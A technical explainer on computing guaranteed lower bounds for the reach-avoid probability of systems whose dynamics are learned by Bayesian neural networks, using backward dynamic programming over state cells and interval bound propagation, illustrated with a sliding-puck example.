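# Backward dynamic programming over state partitions for reach-avoid probabilities of Bayesian neural network dynamics

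## Bayesian neural network dynamics and the reach-avoid probability

The reach-avoid probability of a controlled system is the chance that it reaches a goal region within a fixed number of steps without first entering a state it must avoid. The standard example is a robot that must cross a floor without touching an obstacle. If no reliable equations for the robot's motion are available, an engineer can use a neural network to learn them from recorded motion. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) represents a probability distribution over networks that fit the recordings, rather than a single network. Given this learned model and a fixed rule for choosing actions (the policy), the method computes a guaranteed lower bound on the model's reach-avoid probability. It uses dynamic programming, starting at the final time step, where the answer is trivial, and working backward over a state space divided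 into small boxes.

*Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method, and the definitions and most of the notation here come from it. Its preprint (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on a puck sliding in the plane. The puck's state is its position and velocity, with two numbers for each, and an action is the force along each axis. At each step, the position increases by 0.35 times the velocity, and the new velocity is 0.93 times the old velocity plus 0.07 times the force. The BNN is not given these equations and has to learn the motion from data, which for the simplest obstacle layout consisted of 15 episodes of 20 trajectories, each at most 25 steps long.

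### Networks with uncertain weights

An ordinary feed-forward network $f^w$ is a chain of layers, where $w$ is the vector of all its weights and biases. Layer $i$ takes the output $z$ of the previous layer and computes $a(W_i z + b_i)$, where $W_i$ is a weight matrix, $b_i$ is a bias vector and the activation function $a$ is applied to each entry. Wicker and colleagues assume that $a$ is continuous and monotonic, as sigmoid, ReLU and tanh are. For the puck they mostly used one hidden layer of 50 sigmoid units. With six inputs (state and action) and four outputs, such a network has 554 weights and biases.

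Normal training picks one $w$. A BNN instead begins with a prior distribution $p(w)$ over all of them and updates it on the data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

The posterior gives more probability to weight vectors that predict the recorded transitions well. Where the data are sparse, many networks with similar posterior probability make quite different predictions, and their disagreement is a usable measure of ignorance. A single trained network provides no such measure, and its prediction looks just as precise for a corner of the room that the puck has never visited. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) justifies using BNNs in control on the grounds that overconfident models early in learning lead to unsafe exploration and worse policies. Gaussian processes,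 the older Bayesian choice, tend to have better calibrated uncertainty but scale poorly to high-dimensional problems with a lot of data.

The denominator is an integral over all possible weight vectors, and its integrand depends on a non-linear network, so nobody can evaluate it exactly for networks of practical size. "The posterior" therefore always means an approximation, and two kinds matter here.

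**Variational inference (VI)** approximates the posterior with a Gaussian $q(w)$, whose parameters are optimised to minimise a divergence between $q$ and the true posterior. This takes comparatively little computation, and the resulting density has a formula and is easy to sample from. However, a Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot accurately represent a posterior with several.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. It treats the weight vector as the position of a particle in a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. It repeatedly gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for a few steps, and accepts or rejects its final position by a rule that makes the chain of positions converge to the posterior. The result is a finite list of weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$, and the approximate posterior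 gives each of them probability $1/M$. The approximation becomes exact as $M \to \infty$. The puck experiments used $M = 500$ for two of the obstacle layouts and $M = 250$ for the third.

Every probability the method certifies is computed under the posterior the user supplies, so the choice of inference method matters. On one layout, Wicker and colleagues ran the procedure with both variational inference (VI) and HMC, for policies learned in the ordinary way. Averaged over the state space, the certified lower bound was 0.399 with VI and 0.212 with HMC, while the share of simulated trajectories that succeeded was similar (0.832 and 0.789). They attribute the gap to VI's known tendency to understate uncertainty, since its uncertainty about the dynamics on this task was five to ten times smaller than HMC's. The higher bound is therefore not evidence that the puck is safer. Their variational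 posterior was also slightly unusual because it came from SWAG, which does not use a prior over the weights, whereas the 2021 experiments used VOGN with a Gaussian prior.

### From a network to a moving system

To turn the BNN into a model of motion, feed its prediction back in as the next input. The state $x_k$ at time $k$ is a vector of $n$ real numbers, and

$$x_k = f^{w}(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k, \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k).$$

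Here $u_k$ is the action and $\pi_k$ the policy at time $k$, a deterministic function from the current state to an action in a closed and bounded set. The policy may change with $k$, and it may be a lookup table or a second neural network. In this setting, no policy that uses randomness or earlier states can do better than the best policy of this form. The noise $v_k$ is Gaussian and independent across dimensions, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension at all times.

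Two things are random in this equation, the weights and the noise. Averaging over both gives the posterior predictive density, which measures how likely the next state is to be $\bar x$ if the current state is $x$ and the action is $u$:

$$p(\bar x \mid (x,u), D) = \int \mathcal N(\bar x \mid f^w(x,u), \sigma^2 I)\; p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

The predictive density is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each weight vector's prediction and weighted by the posterior. With an HMC posterior, it is an average of $M$ Gaussian densities.

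Integrating the density over a set of states $X$ gives the one-step transition probability, the chance that the next state lands in $X$:

$$T(X \mid x,u) = \int_X p(\bar x \mid (x,u), D)\, d\bar x = \int \left[\int_X \mathcal N(\bar x \mid f^w(x,u), \sigma^2 I)\, d\bar x\right] p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

The two expressions are equal because the order of integration does not matter (Fubini's theorem). In the first, we compute the distribution of the next state and then the probability it assigns to $X$. In the second, we compute the probability that a single network's prediction plus noise falls in $X$, then average over networks. The inner bracket is easy to compute. If $X$ is a box, it is a product of $n$ one-dimensional normal probabilities. The outer integral over weights is hard, and the certification method uses the second form because there are good tools for finding regions of weight space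 whose networks all send $x$ into $X$.

### The reach-avoid probability

Three items specify the task. The goal $G$ is the set of states to reach. The safe set $S$ contains the states that the system may pass through on the way, and it does not overlap $G$. The horizon $N$ is the number of steps allowed. Any state in neither $S$ nor $G$ counts as unsafe: for the puck, the obstacles and everything beyond the edge of the arena. From a start $x_0$, under policy $\pi$, the reach-avoid probability is

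$$P_{reach}(G,S,x_0,[0,N] \mid \pi) = \Pr\left[\exists k \in [0,N]: x_k \in G \ \text{and}\ x_{i} \in S \ \text{for all}\ 0 \le i < k \;\middle|\; x_0, \pi\right].$$

A trajectory succeeds if it is in the goal at some time $k$ and in the safe set at all earlier times. A trajectory that starts in $G$ succeeds immediately. Its behavior after first reaching $G$ doesn't matter, so a puck that slides through the goal and hits a wall two steps later still counts as a success. If the puck is meant to stop in the goal, $G$ has to include that requirement, for instance by containing only low velocities. The definition also checks the system only at whole time steps. A puck with speed 0.5 along one axis moves 0.175 between checks, so it could pass through an obstacle thinner than that undetected.

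### Fresh weights at every step

The system equation does not specify whether the model draws the weights once, at the start of a trajectory, or again at each step. Wicker and colleagues draw them independently at each step and describe this as common practice.

For example, suppose there is no noise, the puck has two steps to reach the goal, and the posterior gives probability 1/2 to a network that moves the puck from its start straight into the goal and 1/2 to a network that leaves it where it is. If the weights are redrawn at each step, the puck fails only if the second network is drawn twice, so the reach-avoid probability is 3/4. If the weights are drawn once for the whole trajectory, the probability is 1/2, because a puck that stays put on the first step also stays put on the second.

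Drawing fresh weights at each step makes the state a Markov process, meaning that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, and $T$ describes the process completely. A backward recursion over states needs this property. Fixed weights do not provide it. In the same example, seeing the puck fail to move would reveal which network is in force, so the current position alone would no longer determine the probabilities of what comes next. Making $w$ part of the state would restore the property, but for the puck with a Gaussian posterior this would raise the state dimension from 4 to 558.

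Drawing new weights at each step is a debatable model of the real system, though. The uncertainty in a posterior is mostly ignorance about one fixed law of motion, and resampling treats that ignorance as noise. The guarantee therefore applies to the resampled process, whose reach-avoid probability can be higher or lower than that of a single fixed network.

### The exact backward recursion

Let $V_k(x)$ stand for the probability of success from state $x$ at time $k$, with $N-k$ steps left. At the end there is no time to move, so success means being in the goal already. Write $\mathbf 1_G(x)$ for the function that is 1 if $x$ is in $G$ and 0 otherwise, and likewise $\mathbf 1_S$. Then

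$$V_N(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x),$$

$$V_k(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x) + \mathbf 1_S(x) \int V_{k+1}(\bar x)\; p(\bar x \mid (x,\pi_k(x)), D)\, d\bar x.$$

The value is 1 at a goal state and 0 at an unsafe state, where both indicators are 0. At a safe state, it is the expected value of $V_{k+1}$ at the next state. Since $G$ and $S$ do not overlap, at most one of the two terms is nonzero, which keeps $V_k$ between 0 and 1. In the toy case, the values at the start are $V_2 = 0$, $V_1 = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12$, and $V_0 = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, as before.

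Wicker and colleagues prove by induction from $k = N$ downward that the recursion computes the reach-avoid probability. Let $P_k(x)$ be the reach-avoid probability over the window from $k$ to $N$, given $x_k = x$. They show that $P_k = V_k$ for every $k$.

At $k = N$ the window holds a single state, and both sides equal $\mathbf 1_G(x)$.

Now suppose that $P_{k+1} = V_{k+1}$. If $x$ is in the goal, or in neither set, then $P_k(x)$ is 1 or 0 and agrees with the formula. That leaves $x$ in $S$. Sort the successful trajectories by the time $j$ at which they first enter $G$. These groups cannot overlap, because a trajectory that enters at time $j$ was in $S$, and hence outside $G$, at all earlier times. Their probabilities therefore add up:

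$$P_k(x) = \sum_{j=k+1}^{N} \Pr\left[x_j \in G,\ x_i \in S \ \text{for}\ k \le i < j \mid x_k = x\right].$$

Next, condition on the state $\bar x$ at time $k+1$. The term $j = k+1$ is the chance that $\bar x$ is in $G$. Every later term requires $\bar x$ to be in $S$ and the rest of the trajectory to succeed from there. For $\bar x$ in $S$, write $L(\bar x)$ for the chance that a trajectory at $\bar x$ at time $k+1$ enters $G$ at one of the later times up to $N$ and stays in $S$ until then. This gives

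$$P_k(x) = \int \bigl[\mathbf 1_G(\bar x) + \mathbf 1_S(\bar x)\, L(\bar x)\bigr]\; p(\bar x \mid (x,\pi_k(x)), D)\, d\bar x.$$

By the Markov property, the probability $L(\bar x)$ depends on $\bar x$ but not on $x$. This is the only step in the proof that needs fresh weights. The square bracket is $P_{k+1}(\bar x)$ written out, which equals $V_{k+1}(\bar x)$ by the induction hypothesis, so the right-hand side becomes the recursion for $V_k(x)$. At $k = 0$ this gives $V_0(x_0) = P_{reach}(G,S,x_0,[0,N] \mid \pi)$.

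The recursion applies to any Markov process with a known transition probability, including a BNN whose weights are drawn afresh at each step. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) develops the theory for systems that mix continuous motion with random jumps between modes, such as a building where each room has its own heater and at most one heater may run at a time. It proves a recursion of the same form for the probability of ever entering a given set, and shows how dynamic programming also finds the policy that best keeps the system out of it. Its problem has only two regions, a safe set and its complement. *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games* (Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues) treats the reach-avoid problem, which adds a target region, and includes a rational adversary who works against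 the controller.

### Why the integral has no closed form

The recursion is exact but cannot be computed as it stands. The posterior predictive density generally has no closed form because it averages over the weights of a non-linear network, so even the first backward step requires an integral that cannot be solved analytically.

An HMC posterior helps for exactly one step. If the goal is a box with sides $[a_d, b_d]$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, then for a safe state $x$ with action $u = \pi_{N-1}(x)$

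$$V_{N-1}(x) = \frac1M \sum_{i=1}^{M} \prod_{d=1}^{n} \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_d - f^{w_i}_d(x,u)}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a_d - f^{w_i}_d(x,u)}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

which a computer evaluates in no time. But $V_{N-2}$ is the average of this function over the next state, and the next state now sits inside the network, inside $\Phi$, inside a product, with the policy in there as well. That integral has no closed form, and each further step wraps another layer around it. The recursion also needs $V_{k+1}$ at every state where the next step could land, which is a continuum of values and no finite table.

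Simulation avoids all this by drawing weights and noise at each step of a trajectory and counting the trajectories that succeed. The success rates quoted above come from this procedure. They are estimates with sampling error, however, and apply only to the simulated starting states. A guarantee for every state in a region requires a different method.

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti et al., 2020) gives a computable lower bound on the probability, under the posterior, that a network maps every input in a given set into a given region of outputs. The bound was developed for single predictions, to measure how often a network drawn from the posterior would be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to alter its output. The paper tests it on a regression task, aircraft collision avoidance and images of handwritten digits, using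 BNNs with up to millions of parameters. If the input set is a small box of states and the output region is a set of states from which success is already likely, the same bound covers one step of the recursion for the whole box at once.

Most of the same group, joined by Alessandro Abate, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, combined the two parts in a 2021 conference paper by applying the one-step bound at each stage of the backward pass. The 2024 article keeps that scheme and adds new algorithms for choosing the policy, the comparison of inference methods, and a closer study of how the computation scales.

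## Replacing the exact recursion with a lower bound for each cell

A computer cannot store $V_{k+1}$ at every state, but it can store one number for each of many small boxes of states. To be a guaranteed lower bound, the number stored for a box at step $k$ must be no larger than $V_k$ at the worst state in the box. The value of $V_k$ at the centre of the box would be a reasonable estimate, but it would not guarantee anything about the other states.

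### Cells and cell bounds

Let $Q = \{q_1, \dots, q_{n_q}\}$ be a partition of $S \cup G$, meaning a set of non-overlapping cells that together cover the safe set and the goal. Write $z(x)$ for the cell that contains state $x$. The cell bound $K_k(q)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

$$K_k(q) \le V_k(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in q.$$

The computation fills in a table with one row per time step and one column per cell, working upward from the last row. The lookup-table policies for two of the puck layouts use a grid of 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 entries (two positions, two velocities). A partition of that size has 30,625 cells, so 50 backward steps fill in about 1.5 million numbers.

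The last row requires no network at all:

$$K_N(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \subseteq G,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cells do not cover the obstacles or the area outside the arena. Next states that land there are assigned the value 0 at every time step, which is exact because $V_k$ is 0 at every unsafe state. Obstacles affect the calculation only through these zeros.

Boxes do not always line up with the edges of a task's regions. In Zigzag, the hardest puck layout, some boxes will straddle the edges of the five triangular obstacles. A box that contains even one unsafe state must have the bound 0, because $V_k$ is 0 at that state. The definitions of Wicker and colleagues also give 0 at every time step to a box that lies partly in $S$ and partly in $G$, because it is a subset of neither set. This bound is sound but looser than necessary. The rule for safe cells, given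 below, works for such a box too, because $V_k$ is 1 at its goal states and no bound can exceed 1.

### The noise box

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so from any cell the next state could land anywhere, including inside an obstacle. A worst case over all possible noise would therefore give a lower bound of 0 for every cell outside the goal. The method takes the worst case only over noise of ordinary size and counts any larger noise as failure.

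Choose a probability $\eta$ between 0 and 1 and set

$$\epsilon = \sigma\sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(\eta),$$

where erf is the error function. With this choice, the noise in any one dimension lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ with probability exactly $\eta$. For $\eta = 0.99$, the value Wicker and colleagues report using, $\epsilon$ is about $2.58\sigma$. The noise is independent across dimensions, so all $n$ components fall within their limits together with probability $\eta^n$. The noise box is $B = [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n$. For the puck, with $n = 4$, the noise stays in the box on 96.1% of steps.

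Once the noise is confined to $B$, a given network moves a given state into a box with sides of length $2\epsilon$ around the network's prediction. That box touches only finitely many cells, and we can look up all their bounds in the row below.

### Levels and projecting weight sets

The lower bound must also account for uncertainty in the weights. For a given cell, some networks in the posterior might send every state to cells from which success is likely, while others send some states into an obstacle. The bound has to combine the posterior probability of the first group of networks with the probability of success from the cells they reach.

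Wicker and colleagues do this by sorting destinations into ranges. Take probability levels $0 = v_0 \le v_1 \le \dots \le v_{n_p} = 1$. For a cell $q$ at time $k$, the $i$-th projecting weight set contains the weights that send the whole cell, with any noise in the box, to cells whose next-step bounds lie between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$:

$$H_{k,i}^{q} = \left\{ w : v_{i-1} \le K_{k+1}\bigl(z(f^w(x, \pi_k(x)) + \gamma)\bigr) \le v_i \ \text{ for all } x \in q,\ \gamma \in B \right\}.$$

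The condition excludes $w$ from the set if even one state in the cell, combined with one noise value, leads to a destination outside the range. The action is $\pi_k(x)$, so if the policy is a neural network whose output varies within the cell, the condition must hold for every action the policy takes there.

A cell inside $G$ keeps the bound 1 at every time step. For a cell inside $S$, the recursion is

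$$K_k(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1}\; \eta^n \int_{H_{k,i}^{q}} p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Each term is the product of the lowest next-step bound in the range, the probability that the noise stays in its box, and the posterior probability of drawing a network from the set. Computing the sets exactly is intractable, but it is enough to find weight intervals that lie inside them. The next section describes how to find these intervals.

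The first backward step uses $K_N$, which takes only the values 0 and 1, so the only networks that contribute are those that send the whole cell into $G$ for all noise in the box. $K_{N-1}(q)$ is their posterior probability times $\eta^n$ times $v_{n_p-1}$, the lower end of the top range. If the top range starts at 0.8, these networks are weighted by only 0.8, although their next-step bound is 1. The definition allows two levels to be equal, so setting $v_{n_p-1} = 1$ for this step removes the loss.

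For a later step, suppose the levels are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Networks with 60% of the posterior probability send one safe cell of the puck to cells with bounds of 0.85 and 0.9. Another 30% send it to cells with bounds of 0.75 and 0.82, and the last 10% send part of it into an obstacle. The 60% group belongs to the range from 0.8 to 1 and contributes $0.8 \times 0.6$. The 30% group has destinations on both sides of 0.8, so it belongs to no set and contributes nothing. The result is $0.961 \times 0.48 \approx 0.46$.

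The bound depends on the choice of levels. With 0, 0.75 and 1, both groups fall in the top range and the bound rises to $0.961 \times 0.75 \times 0.9 \approx 0.65$. Adding levels can also lower the bound. If 0.87 were added to the original list, it would split the destinations of the 60% group as well, and the bound would drop to 0. Narrower ranges give a more accurate value to each network that fits inside one, but fewer networks fit. The bound is sound for any choice of levels, so a bad choice only makes it looser.

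### Why a cell bound never exceeds the true value

Wicker and colleagues' theorem says that if the projecting weight sets for each cell and time step do not overlap, then

$$K_k(q) \le \inf_{x \in q} V_k(x) \quad \text{for every cell } q \text{ and every } k.$$

The proof is by induction from $k = N$ downward, like the proof for the exact recursion. At $k = N$, a cell inside $G$ has $K_N = V_N = 1$, and every other cell has the bound 0, which cannot exceed $V_N$.

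Now suppose that the bounds for time $k+1$ are correct, so $K_{k+1}(z(\bar x)) \le V_{k+1}(\bar x)$ at every state $\bar x$. This includes unsafe states, where both sides are 0. For a cell in $G$, both $K_k$ and $V_k$ are 1. The case that needs work is a cell $q$ in $S$. Pick any state $x$ in it, and let $u = \pi_k(x)$. Writing the next state as the network's prediction plus noise $\gamma$, the exact recursion becomes

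$$V_k(x) = \int \left[ \int V_{k+1}\bigl(f^w(x,u) + \gamma\bigr)\, \mathcal N(\gamma \mid 0, \sigma^2 I)\, d\gamma \right] p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

**Drop the noise outside the box.** $V_{k+1}$ is a probability and therefore never negative, so integrating over less noise can only reduce the total:

$$V_k(x) \ge \int \left[ \int_{B} V_{k+1}\bigl(f^w(x,u) + \gamma\bigr)\, \mathcal N(\gamma \mid 0, \sigma^2 I)\, d\gamma \right] p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

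This gives up at most $1 - \eta^n$, the chance that the noise leaves the box.

**Take the worst noise inside the box.** Replace $V_{k+1}$ in the inner integral by its smallest value over $B$. That value does not depend on $\gamma$, so it comes out of the integral, and what remains is the probability of the box, $\eta^n$:

$$V_k(x) \ge \eta^n \int \inf_{\gamma \in B} V_{k+1}\bigl(f^w(x,u) + \gamma\bigr)\; p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

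This loosens the bound only slightly if all the cells the noise can reach have similar values. But if one corner of the noise box touches an obstacle, the network contributes nothing to the bound, even if noise from that corner is very unlikely.

**Restrict to the weight sets.** The integrand is still non-negative, so we can throw away all networks that belong to no set:

$$V_k(x) \ge \eta^n \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} \int_{H_{k,i}^{q}} \inf_{\gamma \in B} V_{k+1}\bigl(f^w(x,u) + \gamma\bigr)\; p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

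The sets must not overlap at this step of the proof, because a sum of integrals over overlapping sets counts some networks more than once and can exceed the integral over all weights.

**Apply the induction hypothesis and use the lower end of each level.** For any $w$ in $H_{k,i}^{q}$ and any $\gamma$ in $B$,

$$V_{k+1}\bigl(f^w(x,u) + \gamma\bigr) \ge K_{k+1}\bigl(z(f^w(x,u) + \gamma)\bigr) \ge v_{i-1}.$$

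The left inequality is the induction hypothesis, and the right one is the definition of the set. Putting $v_{i-1}$ into the integrals gives

$$V_k(x) \ge \eta^n \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1} \int_{H_{k,i}^{q}} p(w \mid D)\, dw = K_k(q).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $x$ in the cell, which completes the proof. The argument supports $v_{i-1}$, not $v_i$, although the theorem on choosing policies in the same article has $v_i$.

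The argument also holds if we replace each weight set with a subset of it, because that only removes non-negative terms. The method therefore never needs the exact sets. A program that finds half of the good networks still produces a correct lower bound, but the bound is about half as high as it could be.

The sets of networks can overlap under the definition as printed, because neighbouring ranges share an endpoint. Suppose the levels are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and every destination within reach has a next-step bound of exactly 0.8. Then every network belongs both to the set for 0.4 to 0.8 and to the set for 0.8 to 1. The sum is $0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2$, and multiplying by $\eta^n$ still gives 1.15, which cannot be a probability. Wicker and colleagues note that taking intersections and complements can always remove the overlap. A simpler fix is to exclude the upper end from every range but the last,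 so that a bound of exactly 0.8 belongs only to the range that starts there.

### The ceiling from the noise box

Every backward step multiplies by $\eta^n$, and these factors accumulate. To see how they limit the bound, take a state $x$ in $S$ at time $k$ with action $u$, and consider zero noise, which is always inside the box. If $w$ is in the $i$-th weight set, then $v_{i-1}$ is at most $K_{k+1}(z(f^w(x,u)))$, so

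$$K_k(z(x)) \le \eta^n \int K_{k+1}\bigl(z(f^w(x,u))\bigr)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

The bound at $x$ is therefore at most $\eta^n$ times the largest next-step bound that any network can reach from $x$ without noise. If every network needs at least $m$ steps to bring the state into $G$, we can apply this inequality $m$ times before reaching a cell with bound 1, which gives

$$K_k(z(x)) \le \eta^{nm}.$$

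A Gaussian posterior gives some tiny probability to networks under which the system jumps to the goal $G$ immediately, so the bound can exceed the ceiling, but by no more than the probability of reaching $G$ in fewer than $m$ steps.

For a four-dimensional state such as the puck's, the ceilings are:

| Steps needed to reach $G$ | $\eta = 0.99$ ($\epsilon \approx 2.58\sigma$) | $\eta = 0.999$ ($\epsilon \approx 3.29\sigma$) |
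|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

These numbers come from the limited width of the noise box, not from how dangerous the task is. Over 50 steps, the model draws 200 noise components, and the chance that all of them stay within $2.58\sigma$ is 0.13. The other 87% of trajectories count as failures, although a single unusually large push to one velocity component is usually harmless. Smaller cells and more posterior sampling can't raise this ceiling, which holds even if every other step of the calculation is exact. Within this scheme, only a larger $\eta$ can raise it, by widening the noise box.

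The ceiling is also a quick check on reported results, and some published ones fail it. In the 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues describe bounds close to 1 for puck states "order of magnitude time steps away" from the goal. If that means about ten steps, the ceiling at their stated $\eta$ of 0.99 is 0.67. In the later article, for the layout with a single obstacle between start and goal, they report that the policy optimised for the bound has a mean bound of 0.789 over all states and a bound above zero at 80.8% of them. The mean over those certified states alone is therefore about 0.976. No state outside the goal can have a bound above 0.961, so at least 40% of the certified states would have to be in the goal, which seems unlikely for a navigation task. My best guess is that the computation used a larger $\eta$ than stated or left out the factor $\eta^n$. A larger $\eta$ is legitimate if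 the noise box grows with it, but without the factor the result is no longer a proven lower bound.

### Using the smallest next-step bound instead of levels

The levels are not essential. In the example above, the networks that together have 30% of the posterior probability contributed nothing because their destinations had bounds on both sides of 0.8. The lowest of those bounds was 0.75, so it is sound to count these networks at 0.75.

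To do this in general, take weight intervals $\hat H_1, \dots, \hat H_r$ that do not overlap. A weight interval is a box in weight space, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. For each interval, find all the cells where the next state can land, starting from any state in $q$, with any weights in the interval and any noise in $B$. Let $m_j$ be the smallest $K_{k+1}$ among these cells, or 0 if the next state can land outside $S$ and $G$. For a cell in $S$, the new rule is

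$$K_k(q) = \eta^n \sum_{j=1}^{r} m_j \int_{\hat H_j} p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

The proof is the same as before up to the step that takes the worst noise in the box. We then restrict the integral to the intervals instead of the weight sets. For any $w$ in $\hat H_j$ and any noise in the box, the next state lands in a cell whose bound is at least $m_j$, so $V_{k+1}$ is at least $m_j$ there by the induction hypothesis. The intervals must not overlap, for the same reason that the weight sets must not.

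In the example, if each group is a single interval, the 60% group now has the value 0.85 and the 30% group has 0.75. The bound is $0.961 \times (0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.3 \times 0.75) \approx 0.71$, compared with 0.46 for the original levels and 0.65 for the better levels.

For the same intervals, this rule is never worse than the levels rule. If all the destinations of an interval have bounds between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$, the levels rule counts the interval at $v_{i-1}$, which is at most $m_j$. If the destinations span more than one range, the levels rule counts it at 0. The rule remains at least as good over the whole backward pass, because higher bounds at time $k+1$ cannot lower the smallest values used at time $k$. It also requires no extra computation, since checking whether an interval belongs to a range already requires finding the smallest next-step bound among its destinations.

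Splitting a weight interval in two can never lower the bound. Each half can reach only cells that the whole interval could reach, so the smallest value among the cells it reaches is at least as high as before. Adding a level, by contrast, can reduce the bound to 0, as we saw.

With an HMC posterior, we can take this refinement all the way and make each of the $M$ samples its own interval of zero width. The rule becomes

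$$K_k(q) = \frac{\eta^n}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} m(w_j),$$

where $m(w_j)$ is the smallest next-step bound that the network with weights $w_j$ can reach from the cell. When Wicker and colleagues compare candidate actions for a cell, they average these same smallest values over networks sampled from the posterior. They leave out $\eta^n$, which is harmless for ranking the actions, as it is the same for all of them, but the average must include it before anyone can use it as a bound.

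## Certifying one step from one cell with weight intervals

To fill in one entry of the table of cell bounds, we need weights for which one step of the network maps the whole cell into a chosen target. The subroutine that finds them takes a cell $q$, a policy $\pi_k$ and a target $X$, which is a set of cells such as all those with a next-step bound of at least 0.8. It returns a one-step certificate, a proven lower bound on the probability that one step from any point in $q$ lands in $X$. Wicker and colleagues developed the core of the subroutine in their 2020 paper on single predictions. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) extended it to upper bounds and sampled posteriors. The reach-avoid method adds only the policy and the noise.

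### The steps

The subroutine repeats these steps for a chosen number of samples:

1. Draw a weight vector $w'$ from the posterior.
2. Widen it by a margin $\rho_w$ into the weight interval $\hat H = [w' - \rho_w,\, w' + \rho_w]$.
3. Find a box $[\pi^L, \pi^U]$ that contains the action $\pi_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in the cell.
4. Push the cell, the action box and the weight interval through the network. This gives a box $[f^L, f^U]$ that contains $f^w(x, \pi_k(x))$ for every $x$ in $q$ and every $w$ in $\hat H$.
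5. Add the noise box, which widens the result to $[f^L - \epsilon,\, f^U + \epsilon]$ in each dimension.
6. Accept $\hat H$ if this output box lies entirely in $X$. Otherwise discard it.

The certificate is the posterior probability of the union of all accepted intervals, multiplied by $\eta^n$ to account for the noise. The rule that uses the smallest next-step bound doesn't need a target. It replaces step 6 with a lookup of the smallest $K_{k+1}$ in the output box and keeps any interval where this value is positive.

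Step 3 takes no work if the policy is a lookup table with one action per cell. If the policy is a neural network (the puck's neural policies have 36 hidden units), interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the box. The box doesn't record which action goes with which state, so the later steps combine every state in the cell with every action in the box. Suppose the cell is $0.4 \le x \le 0.6$, the policy is $u = -x$ and the network computes $x + u$. The next state is always 0, but the boxes for $x$ and $u$ only bound it between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.

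If an interval is accepted, every next state that the interval, the cell and the noise box allow is in the target, because the output box contains all of these states. A rejected interval may also have this property, since the part of the output box outside the target may contain no reachable state. The guarantee is not statistical, because the random draws in step 1 only determine where to look for intervals. Poor draws waste time but do not make the bound wrong. A later section covers better ways to search for weight sets.

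The certificate is also conservative because it counts a network only if it works for every state in the cell. Suppose 10% of the networks miss the target only from the left half of a cell, and another 10% miss it only from the right half. The chance of landing in the target is 0.9 from any one state, but the certificate can't exceed 0.8. Wicker and colleagues prove the general inequality that the probability that a network works everywhere in a set is at most the probability that it works at the worst point. Smaller cells narrow the gap between these two probabilities.

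### Interval bound propagation with uncertain weights

IBP for ordinary networks has fixed weights and a box of inputs. Here both vary. Take one layer with inputs $z_j$ between $z_j^L$ and $z_j^U$, weights $W_{ij}$ between $W_{ij}^L$ and $W_{ij}^U$, and biases $b_i$ between $b_i^L$ and $b_i^U$. For each product $W_{ij} z_j$, compute

$$t_{ij}^L = \min\{W_{ij}^L z_j^L,\; W_{ij}^U z_j^L,\; W_{ij}^L z_j^U,\; W_{ij}^U z_j^U\},$$

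and let $t_{ij}^U$ be the largest of the same four numbers. These four are enough because the product is linear in the weight for a fixed input and linear in the input for a fixed weight, so its extremes lie at the corners. Then add up:

$$\zeta_i^L = \sum_j t_{ij}^L + b_i^L, \qquad \zeta_i^U = \sum_j t_{ij}^U + b_i^U.$$

The activation function $a$ is increasing, like sigmoid or ReLU, so the layer's output lies between $a(\zeta_i^L)$ and $a(\zeta_i^U)$. These bounds form the input box for the next layer.

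A small example is a system with one state variable $x$, one action variable $u$, and a single-layer network that predicts the next state as $W_1 x + W_2 u + b$.

| Term | Ranges | Four products | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1 x$ | $W_1 \in [0.9, 1.1]$, $x \in [0.4, 0.6]$ | 0.36, 0.44, 0.54, 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| $W_2 u$ | $W_2 \in [0.3, 0.5]$, $u \in [-0.2, 0.1]$ | −0.06, −0.10, 0.03, 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
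| $b$ | $[-0.05, 0.05]$ | | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | | 0.21 | 0.76 |

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the output box is $[0.11, 0.86]$. We accept the weight interval if the target is $[0.1, 0.9]$ and reject it if the target is $[0.2, 0.9]$. The weight margin causes the rejection, because with the weights and bias fixed at their midpoints (1, 0.4 and 0), the output box would be $[0.22, 0.74]$, which fits both targets. If this were a hidden layer with sigmoid activation, the midpoint box would become $[0.55, 0.68]$ after the activation.

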